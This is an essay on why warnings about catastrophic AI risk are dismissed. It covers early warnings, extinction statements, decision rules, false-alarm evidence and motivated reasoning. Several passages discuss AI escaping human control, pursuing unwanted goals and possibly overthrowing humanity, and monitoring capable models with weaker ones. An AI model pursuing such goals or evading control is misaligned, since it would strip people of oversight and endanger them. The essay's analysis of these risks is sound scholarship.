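# Why warnings about advanced AI are often dismissed, and what protecting or rewarding the people who give them can do

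## What a warning is and where it can fail

For about as long as electronic computers have existed, some of the people who design or study them have said that sufficiently capable machines could do catastrophic harm. Their central worry is loss of control. Artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most mental work might pursue goals that nobody wanted, and people might be unable to stop it. In the most serious version of the claim, humanity dies out. Among those in a position to act, some have called the idea science fiction, many have agreed with it in public and carried on as before, and a few have set up new institutions in response.

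Whether a warning is true is a separate question from how people receive it, since listeners can take a mistaken warning seriously and ignore a correct one.

### Warnings, forecasts, complaints and reports

A warning is a claim that a serious harm may occur, made to people who could act to prevent it. A forecast also states what will or may happen, but it doesn't have to be addressed to anyone who could act on it. A complaint concerns a grievance, usually the speaker's own and usually about something that has already happened. A report of wrongdoing alleges that someone has broken a law or a rule, so it depends on evidence about an act, while a warning depends on evidence about the future. These categories overlap. An engineer who writes that her employer skipped a legally required safety test, and that the system may fail as a result, is both reporting wrongdoing and giving a warning.

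In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory of computing, made a forecast but didn't ask anyone to act on it. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and reasoned that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore "expect the machines to take control" at some stage. He expected opposition to building such machines on religious grounds and from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, though he thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken. Historians still disagree about how much he was joking.

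A decision-maker dismisses a warning by ignoring it, disbelieving it, or accepting it but not acting on it. Saying that a warning was dismissed doesn't imply that the decision-maker was wrong, because disbelief is sometimes the right response. Uptake is the broader term for whether anyone examines, believes and acts on a warning once somebody has voiced it.

### Four points of failure

In Hidden Brain's *The Cassandra Curse*, an American radio episode on the psychology of warnings, the journalist Shankar Vedantam said that after a disaster, people suspect that someone knew and said nothing, that someone spoke up and nobody believed them, or that someone convinced people who then did nothing. Someone may also have given a warning that never reached anyone with the power to act, a failure that falls between silence and disbelief.

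Silence is the hardest of these to document, because a warning that nobody gives leaves no record. For AI, some indirect evidence comes from May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the organisers' preamble, which said that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks and that they hoped a short text would open up discussion. This is the organisers' own account and comes from people who did speak, and nobody knows how many others kept quiet.

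Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had trouble reaching people with his warnings. Markoff (2013) described a vision of the machine age that Wiener wrote in 1949 and that "never saw the light of day", though his books of 1948 and 1950 were published. A warning can also fail by reaching the wrong people. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints Wiener's judgement that labour union officials knew all about wage disputes but were "totally unprepared" for the larger questions that automation raised. He was writing about jobs, but a warning about controlling AI could fail in the same way.

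Policymakers tend to regard existential risk from AI as overblown and speculative, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). The think-tank commentary called this disbelief "all to the good" for the time being, because progress seemed to be slowing and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That assessment looked much weaker fourteen months later, when OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States out of concern that the technology could accelerate its own development, as Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported.

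The last way a warning can fail is that people believe it but do not act on it. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, told Hidden Brain about an official in one of Samantha Power's books who said he could do nothing unless his telephones were ringing. He may well have believed the warning, but the public was not pressing him to act. The AI example is odder because some of the people who could act also gave the warning. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies went on building more capable systems. The companies also do safety research, so it would be unfair to say they did nothing. But if the signatures were sincere, lack of belief cannot explain why development continued.

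### Who has warned about advanced AI, and what followed

Wiener went further than Turing's forecast. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) adapts a lecture he gave the previous December to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He was already arguing with people who "pooh-poohed the dangers". By his account, they did so because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and concluded that machines must always stay subject to their makers.

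Wiener replied that checkers programs could already learn from past games, and that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they beat the people who had programmed them. He added that machines act faster than people think, so human criticism of what a machine is doing may arrive long after it could have helped. He imagined a machine that learned from war games how to conduct nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore asked anyone using such a machine to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He did not say who should check this, or what should happen if nobody did.

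I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Six years later he urged speed instead, and began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In the paper's most famous line, he called it the last invention that people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, pointed out that people who quote this line often leave out its ending, the condition that the machine be "docile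 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In 1998, aged 82, Good changed his mind. He wrote that "survival" in his old opening sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He put this in a biographical note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there. After Good's death, Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant, who was probably the only other person who knew the note existed.

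Turing, Wiener and Good did not propose a law or address a government in these texts. Officials therefore had no specific proposal to accept or refuse, and their inaction hardly counts as dismissal.

Later warnings had clearer addressees. Brookings traced them from a 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell to an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The leading laboratories did not pause. The one-sentence statement followed in May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as the company heads, though no leader from Meta. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI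 "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They named no measure, which presumably helped so many people to sign but also meant that people could agree without committing to anything.

Even so, officials responded within months. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited the warning in her annual address and called for a global panel of experts on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as ANSA (2023) reported. Britain went further. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the statement and said that when so many of the technology's biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously and to act. His government had already put £100 million into a taskforce. He now announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the following week he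 hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. He also told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and declined to "rush to regulate", because, he said, nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand. Sunak examined the warning, gave it partial credence, and paid for research and testing while leaving the companies free to continue, so neither "heeded" nor "dismissed" describes his response very well.

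The attention did not last. By the Paris summit of early 2025, according to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from existential risk.

The Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding text on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and the public clearly supports it. The institute counted more than 15,000 names on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total above 50,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also reports the institute's own poll, in which 64% of Americans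 wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the second figure that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence, which does not follow.

Eleven months later, the US Congress was still discussing what rules to write. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, lawmakers from both parties called for regulation. Reuters judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier statements by AI company staff. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The warning may have raised the bill's chances, but it did not prompt the work on it, since Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation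 "for quite a while".

### Why most of these people are not whistleblowers

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who could act on it. In everyday speech, the word covers almost any employee who raises an alarm. Statutes are usually narrower. A typical one protects a worker who reasonably believes there is a breach of the law and reports it to a recipient the statute recognises, such as a regulator. Some laws also cover reports of grave dangers that break no rule.

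Many of the people who warn about AI fall outside that pattern. Professors and retired statisticians have no employer to report. A chief executive who signs a statement about the whole industry is not disclosing anything about their own company. Employees come closer, but much of what they fear is lawful, and current and former AI company staff complained about this gap in legal protection in their 2024 "right to warn" letter. Employees also tend to speak about what a technology may do years from now, and to address the public. A social media post may not count as a protected disclosure, even if it reaches millions of people.

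### Cassandra and hindsight

Writers on ignored warnings often invoke Cassandra, the Trojan princess of Greek myth who could see the future but was cursed so that nobody believed her. The podcast Hidden Brain suggested that people also dismissed her because she spoke in riddles, held no office, and asked them to give up their whole picture of their situation. Vedantam contrasted her with Andrew Natsios, the head of the US foreign aid agency, who warned the Bush administration about Darfur in 2003. Natsios had satellite photographs of burned villages and a long political relationship with the president, and his requests fitted existing policy. The government sent aid and put pressure on Sudan. Hundreds of thousands of people still died, and the case for calling the warning effective rests on Meyer's judgement that things would have gone worse without it.

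Cassandra misleads in one respect. The storyteller has guaranteed that she is right, so everyone who doubts her is wrong. Outside myth nobody has that guarantee at the time, and memory sorts the cases badly afterwards. Suppose that experts in some field give 100 warnings of disaster, that officials ignore every one, and that 5 of the disasters happen. The inquiries and the books will be about the 5. A reader of those books would never guess that 95 times out of 100 the official who did nothing saw nothing happen. (Ignoring the warnings may still have been a mistake, if the 5 disasters were bad enough and prevention was cheap.)

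Hindsight can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, because if people act on the warning and succeed, the harm never happens. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have occurred even without preventive action, and it can be very hard to distinguish from a warning that worked. The record is even less informative for extinction, because nobody would be left to note that a warning had been correct. Every extinction warning that anyone can look back on is therefore one that has not come true, however large the risk was. Attempts to judge warnings before the outcome is known, such as the Cassandra coefficient scoring scheme, are partly a response to this difficulty.

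### Speaking and being heard

Silence is a problem on the speaker's side, and so in large part is failing to reach the right person, while disbelief and inaction are problems on the listener's side. Some invented numbers show why the division matters. Suppose that people who see a serious danger speak up half the time, that 80% of their warnings reach someone able to act, and that those listeners believe a quarter of the warnings they receive and act on 40% of the ones they believe. Then 4 dangers in 100 lead to action. If everyone spoke up, 8 would. If every warning also reached someone able to act, 10 would, and the other 90 warnings would fail because listeners didn't believe them or didn't act on them.

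A legal right to disclose, protection from retaliation and payment for reports mainly affect the person giving a warning, while a duty to answer affects the person receiving it. Each side can also influence the other, sometimes unhelpfully. Several people who independently give the same warning are harder to disbelieve than one, but a large number of weak warnings gives a busy official a reason to stop reading them.

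## When it is reasonable to doubt a warning

Officials receive far more warnings than they could act on, and many of them are wrong. To judge how much dismissal needs a psychological explanation, we first need to work out what an unbiased listener would have done.

### A rule for acting on uncertain warnings

The usual starting point is to compare the average loss that an action would prevent with what the action costs. A listener should act when

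p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss, r is the share of that loss the action would avert, and C is the cost of acting, in the same units as L.

Suppose a harm would cost $1 billion, and a precaution costing $10 million would avert a fifth of it. The precaution saves $200 million if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. It is worth its cost if the probability that the danger is real is above 5%, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million.

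A warning raises p, and how far it raises p depends on the record of whoever gives it. Say that only 1% of possible dangers of this kind are real, and that a certain source warns about 80% of the real ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 possible dangers, 10 are real. The source warns about 8 of those, and also about 99 of the 990 harmless ones. So 8 of its 107 warnings are correct, and hearing one raises p from 1% to 7.5%. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

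(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.075

That is above 5%, so the listener should act even though the warning is very probably false. Acting on all 107 warnings would cost 1,070 and save 1,600.

Suppose the source warns about 30% of the harmless dangers instead. It still catches the 8 real ones, but it also gives 297 false alarms, so a warning raises p only to 2.6%. Acting on every warning would cost 3,050 and save only 1,600. Ignoring this source is therefore the right policy, even on the 8 occasions when the source is correct.

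A listener who receives a weak warning can also investigate it or look for a second source. When p is 2.6%, a precaution costing 10 isn't worth it, but an investigation costing 1 would be if it averted about 4% of the loss. Two independent sources with the poor record just described would raise p to 6.7%, enough to justify the full precaution. If the second source has only read the first one's report, p stays at 2.6%. The number of people who sign an open letter therefore matters less than the number who reached its conclusion independently.

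The rule also separates kinds of doubt that people often confuse. A minister who says that a danger is unproven is raising a doubt about p, while one who says that a ban would only move the work abroad is raising a doubt about r and may still accept the warning in full.

### What false alarms cost

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). They are still usually worth heeding, because going to a safe room takes little effort and a tornado can kill. But the time adds up across the country. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under such warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion.

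False alarms may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. If so, each one does some damage later, and C should include that damage. After the Anthropic resignation of September 2026, one lawmaker made a version of this argument about AI, saying that extreme predictions undermine credibility.

The best evidence that false alarms do such damage comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Simmons and Sutter also calculated that the weather service could not reduce casualties by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, or fewer to avoid false alarms, because the gains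 and losses would roughly cancel out.

Later studies made this less clear. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Lost trust doesn't easily explain this, because people can hardly lose trust over a rate they haven't noticed. Something else about those counties may be responsible.

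Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no link between their county's actual false alarm rate and whether they took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to protect themselves. But the surveys were poorly suited to detecting an effect because the county rates had limited variation. The average was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. The surveys also relied on what survivors said they had done, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties. In Japan, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* reports no significant effect among 419 residents warned of heavy rain in 2023, but a sample that small could miss a modest effect.

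Experimental results fit the fable of the boy who cried wolf more closely. Nautilus described an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people received ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed real dangers spent more, even when a safe season was forecast, because they had stopped believing reassurance. Nautilus also reported on Carnation, a town in Washington State where a dam siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. But the local senior centre said the false alarms had left it better prepared.

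A cry-wolf effect probably exists, but its size outside the laboratory is uncertain, especially for AI. People under a tornado warning find out within the hour whether it was false. Someone who hears that AI may escape human control in the next 20 years can't find out that soon, so they can't easily count the warning as a false alarm.

### How many warnings turn out to be false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner tested the claim by critics of precaution that governments keep regulating dangers that don't exist. They checked 88 cases that other writers had called over-regulation against later science, and found only four false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence had shown with high confidence (67% or more)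 that the suspected risk was not there.

| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm raised, but no regulation followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
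| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The paper concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored, but its figures support a narrower claim. Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, which doesn't show how common false alarms are among all warnings, because critics chose the 88 as examples for their books. The result is still embarrassing for those critics, since they presumably picked cases they thought were strong, and 28 turned out to involve real risks. But more than a third of the cases had no settled answer.

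The definition also leaves out false alarms that regulators did not act on. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, and vaccination rates in Britain fell because of it, but Hansen and Tickner did not count it because no regulator acted. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but it excludes the cases in which officials were right to dismiss a warning.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the analysis on different grounds. He argued that it labelled some highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstration of harm. For example, it treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Such loose criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the analysis found so few false alarms.

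A fairer sample comes from Mazur, a Syracuse University scholar who studied 31 controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed them by 1977, so he could not have chosen them for how the warnings turned out a generation later. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reported that with a generation's hindsight he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. These warnings were prominent enough to become public controversies, and the proportion of valid warnings in general could be very different. Still, if about 58% of prominent warnings about technology are right, a policy of ignoring them all would be hard to defend.

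Mazur also looked for early signs that could have separated the valid warnings from the others. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group, and they tended to appear when the news was not already full of other scares. The amount of hype did not distinguish them. These signs are only rough. *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, came from a writer outside any research institution and reached an audience already worried by other scares.

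One of the four genuine false alarms shows how sound a mistaken decision can look at the time. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as anyone knew, a major epidemic had followed every new strain. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could avert half of a loss that size, $135 million was worth spending as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

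The epidemic never came. After 40 million people had been vaccinated, the government suspended the program because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. After thousands of lawsuits, the total cost was probably more than $200 million. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless think it "not at all obvious" that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. The officials do seem to have neglected a cheaper option. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed this. A few members who discussed it during a break thought that distribution would take too long.

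### The Cassandra coefficient

Richard Clarke and Randolph Eddy, two American national security experts, set out to help decision-makers recognise good warnings before the disaster. Their book, reviewed in Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017), describes seven accurate warnings that people in authority failed to heed, then considers possible future disasters, including one from AI. Their method, the Cassandra coefficient, is a series of questions about the warning, the decision-makers who must respond, the person giving the warning, and the critics who reject it, with 24 factors in all (The Washington Times, 2017).

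One factor for the warning itself is "initial occurrence syndrome", the tendency to discount something because it has never happened before. For decision-makers, the factors include diffuse responsibility and reluctance to change an existing agenda. The person giving the warning scores well for proven expertise, reliance on data and, more surprisingly, an off-putting personality. One question about critics is whether they have a personal or professional stake in the matter. Clarke has also offered a simpler test. In remarks reported by MIT News, he said that people with a sound warning give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

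In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke wrote that he and Eddy developed the coefficient from their past cases, and in all seven of those the warning was right. Those cases can indicate how often people with correct warnings are data-driven or abrasive (the 80% in the example above), but not how often people with mistaken warnings have the same traits (the 10% or 30%). The decision in the example depended on that second number.

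Bayesian Investor's *Book review* makes this complaint from a practitioner's perspective. The reviewer, who picks investments for a living, noted that thousands of people as competent as the book's financial Cassandra warn about some company or other, and that their correct warnings look much like their mistaken ones. The reviewer then applied the coefficient to Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud is one of the book's cases. The person giving the warning scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning itself and the critics low, so warnings about Madoff would have received fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might score the case differently, but if careful readers can disagree about a case in the book, the coefficient will not settle a dispute about a new one.

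Clarke and Eddy's AI chapter is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The reviewer thought it presented his concerns fairly well but overstated how many experts agreed with him. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every relevant expert expected an "intelligence explosion" within seventy years, but fewer than half did. AI risk would score high on the coefficient for initial occurrence syndrome, but so would a warning about an alien invasion. The factors are more useful as a list of bad reasons for dismissing a warning. If the only objection to a warning is that "it has never happened before," an official can conclude that the objection is weak, but not that the warning is true.

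### Estimating the risk from AI

Neither rate in the worked example is available for AI. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind these people describe, so nobody can say how often such warnings come before real disasters or before nothing. Mazur's signs are mixed. Many of the people giving the warnings work at recognised scientific institutions, but they have often spoken through open letters instead of ordinary research papers, and at a time when the news was full of other worries about AI.

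Sceptics sometimes cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, but it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this language model but withheld the full version, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was feeble by today's standards, and the episode now looks slightly comic. But the warning concerned misuse of one model, not extinction, and the nine-month delay did little harm. Under the rule, a precaution that does so little harm can be justified even when the danger is improbable.

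Without a track record, people rely on experts, and the experts disagree. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. These estimates are opinions, and they are rough, since the median can double when the wording changes. The survey also predates three years of very fast progress. Still, it shows that concern was common among AI researchers and that most of them thought extinction unlikely.

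Much of the disagreement is about the steps between building very capable AI and losing control of the world to it. Kraus (2025) raised three questions about these steps in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year: how hard it is to give such a system goals people would accept (the alignment problem), whether a system with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people will do before such a system exists.

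Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to designing space probes and nuclear reactors, where an engineer may not get a second chance. They also argue that training shapes an AI as natural selection shaped humans, who ended up craving ice cream instead of whatever would maximise their descendants. Kraus replies that analogies are unreliable for a technology with no precedent, and that engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes, which nobody could do with evolution. Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power, because developers could guard their systems better and use cheaper AI models to monitor the more capable ones, and that each generation of AI might help to make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this last point by arguing that methods that work on a system too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system that is strong enough, and that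 nobody can safely test them on that system. Kraus considers such a sharp break possible but unproven.

Their book includes a story about a fictional AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that faces almost no safety testing or regulation. Kraus found it implausible that the world would be so passive once AI was that capable. In reality, the hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, and by then lawmakers in Washington were at least working on legislation. That fits Kraus's prediction that people would react along the way, though it doesn't show that they will react enough.

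Such doubts lower p without making it negligible. A sceptic might think there is a 40% chance that alignment fails, a 30% chance that a misaligned system could then take over, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it beforehand. Multiplying these gives 6%. This sceptic could fairly say that the catastrophe probably won't happen, and would still be close to the typical respondent in the 2023 survey. Yudkowsky, by contrast, told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Kraus thought such confidence premature, but added that "uncertainty cuts both ways", so it was far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

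### Small probabilities of very large losses

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to people who dismiss the risk from advanced AI as speculative. He was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of "actual risks" and questioned the motives behind the warnings. Price starts from a principle of ordinary safety work, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it.

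Price borrows an illustration from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both places, the more serious mistake determines who has to prove their case. Wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would be the worst mistake of all, so according to Price the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the risk aside. They would need to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just that the evidence for it is incomplete. He applies this even to sceptics who are leading AI researchers, and asks whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

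Price uses commercial aviation to suggest a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million ends badly. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is awkward because this is a rate per flight, and it is not obvious what corresponds to a single flight when people develop a technology once. Even so, almost nobody who calls AI risk speculative claims to know that its probability is below one in 10 million, or anywhere near that low.

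Price's argument covers p and L but leaves out r and C, so it supports examining the risk, which costs little, much more clearly than it supports any particular measure. An obvious objection is that if a large enough loss can make up for any improbability, tiny probabilities of vast losses would justify anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 expected deaths. If the loss includes 10,000 trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the same chance amounts to 10 million expected deaths. A government could then apparently justify almost any expense on the basis of a story that is almost certainly false, and whoever described the biggest disaster would win every argument about priorities. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward for it.

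One response to warnings of very unlikely disasters is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. Most people do this in practice, but any cutoff is arbitrary, and somebody could split a serious risk into many small ones that each fall below it. A better response, at least for policy, is to ask whether anyone can tell which actions would reduce the risk. When a probability is that small and has no evidence behind it, nobody can tell whether a given action would make the disaster more or less likely, and the possible effects in each direction roughly cancel. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises an enormous reward to people who hand over their wallets, but he might just as well be planning to punish them.

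The objection is a good reason to distrust arguments that rest on one chance in a billion. It has much less force against a risk that many researchers in the field put at 5% or 10%, unless there is reason to think their estimates are worthless. Even if the probability of extinction were 1%, far below those estimates, a policy that removed only a hundredth of that risk would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive, on average. A sceptic who accepts those figures can't reject the policy on the ground that extinction is unlikely, but can still reject it for costing too much or for not working. For example, a pause that binds only the most careful companies might let less careful ones take the lead. In that case r would be negative, and a larger L would make the policy look worse.

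## How self-interest shapes the response

Few of the people who decide how fast to develop AI can estimate the probability of a disaster, and the cost of preventing it, without caring what the answer is. A company that accepts a warning may have to delay a product, and a government that accepts it may fear falling behind a rival. Money can lead people to dismiss warnings in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

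### Four mechanisms

Self-interest can lead people to dismiss a warning in several ways. The simplest is deceit, in which an executive believes the warning but denies it. In motivated reasoning, the executive sincerely disbelieves the warning because they have weighed the evidence to favour the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Selection can have the same effect without any biased reasoning, because people who believe the warning leave, never apply, or aren't promoted, and those left in charge are people who always doubted it. In organised doubt, an industry pays for research, publicity and lobbying that make a danger look less certain than it is. This can mislead even officials who have nothing to gain themselves.

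| Mechanism | What the decision-maker privately believes | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | The warning is probably right | Internal documents that contradict public statements |
| Motivated reasoning | The warning is probably wrong | Private estimates that shift with a person's interests, even when accuracy pays |
| Selection | The warning is probably wrong, and was before they took the job | Records of what people thought when they joined, and of who left |
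| Organised doubt | The evidence is too uncertain to act on | Payments, and findings that vary with who funded the research |

The balance of opinion in an organisation can shift without anyone changing their mind if people with one view leave faster than the rest. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 engineers think the work is dangerous, and that each year 20% of the worried engineers leave but only 5% of the others. If the company hires nobody, after five years about 10 of the remaining 64 engineers are worried, so their share has fallen from 30% to about 15%. Training the remaining staff to reason better wouldn't restore that share.

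AI companies probably do select for leaders who believe in the upside of building AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes this point. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, claiming that people who genuinely understood the threat did not start AI companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the case of Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Perhaps the companies select for people who see a danger and think they can manage it.

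In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares think some researchers cynically take the salary while expecting everyone to die, but they put more weight on ordinary optimism, a culture that has become used to extreme risks, and executives not quite feeling what they say they believe.

It can be hard to tell the mechanisms apart even in a single person. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, made arguments that others used before the US Congress in the 1960s to question whether cigarettes cause lung cancer. He smoked himself, which suggests he wasn't lying, since people rarely run a risk they know to be serious just to keep up a pretence. But smoking also gave him a private reason to want cigarettes to be safe.

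### Paying people to be accurate

The best evidence for motivated reasoning comes from experiments in which people earn more by being right. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of material about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One person played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each said what settlement would be fair and guessed what a real judge had awarded based on the same material. Close guesses earned a reward. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each person lost $5,000 in pretend legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement.

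*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports on experiments in which people on opposite sides of a lawsuit read the same case material and guessed how much the judge had awarded. The actual award was $30,560. Across the experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'.

One version of the experiment helps to rule out bluffing. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes how some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others only afterwards, just before they negotiated. More pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles first. Both groups had the same reason to bluff once bargaining began, so the difference most likely arose while they were reading. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication with results largely in line with the original.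 *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Telling people about the bias did not reduce it. They expected it in their opponent but seemed to think themselves immune. Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 98 business students, the researchers asked half the pairs to do this before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 instead of $21,800. The experiment had only 49 pairs, but the exercise is easy enough that a company reviewing a warning could try it, by having its managers write down the best reasons for believing the warning before they decide.

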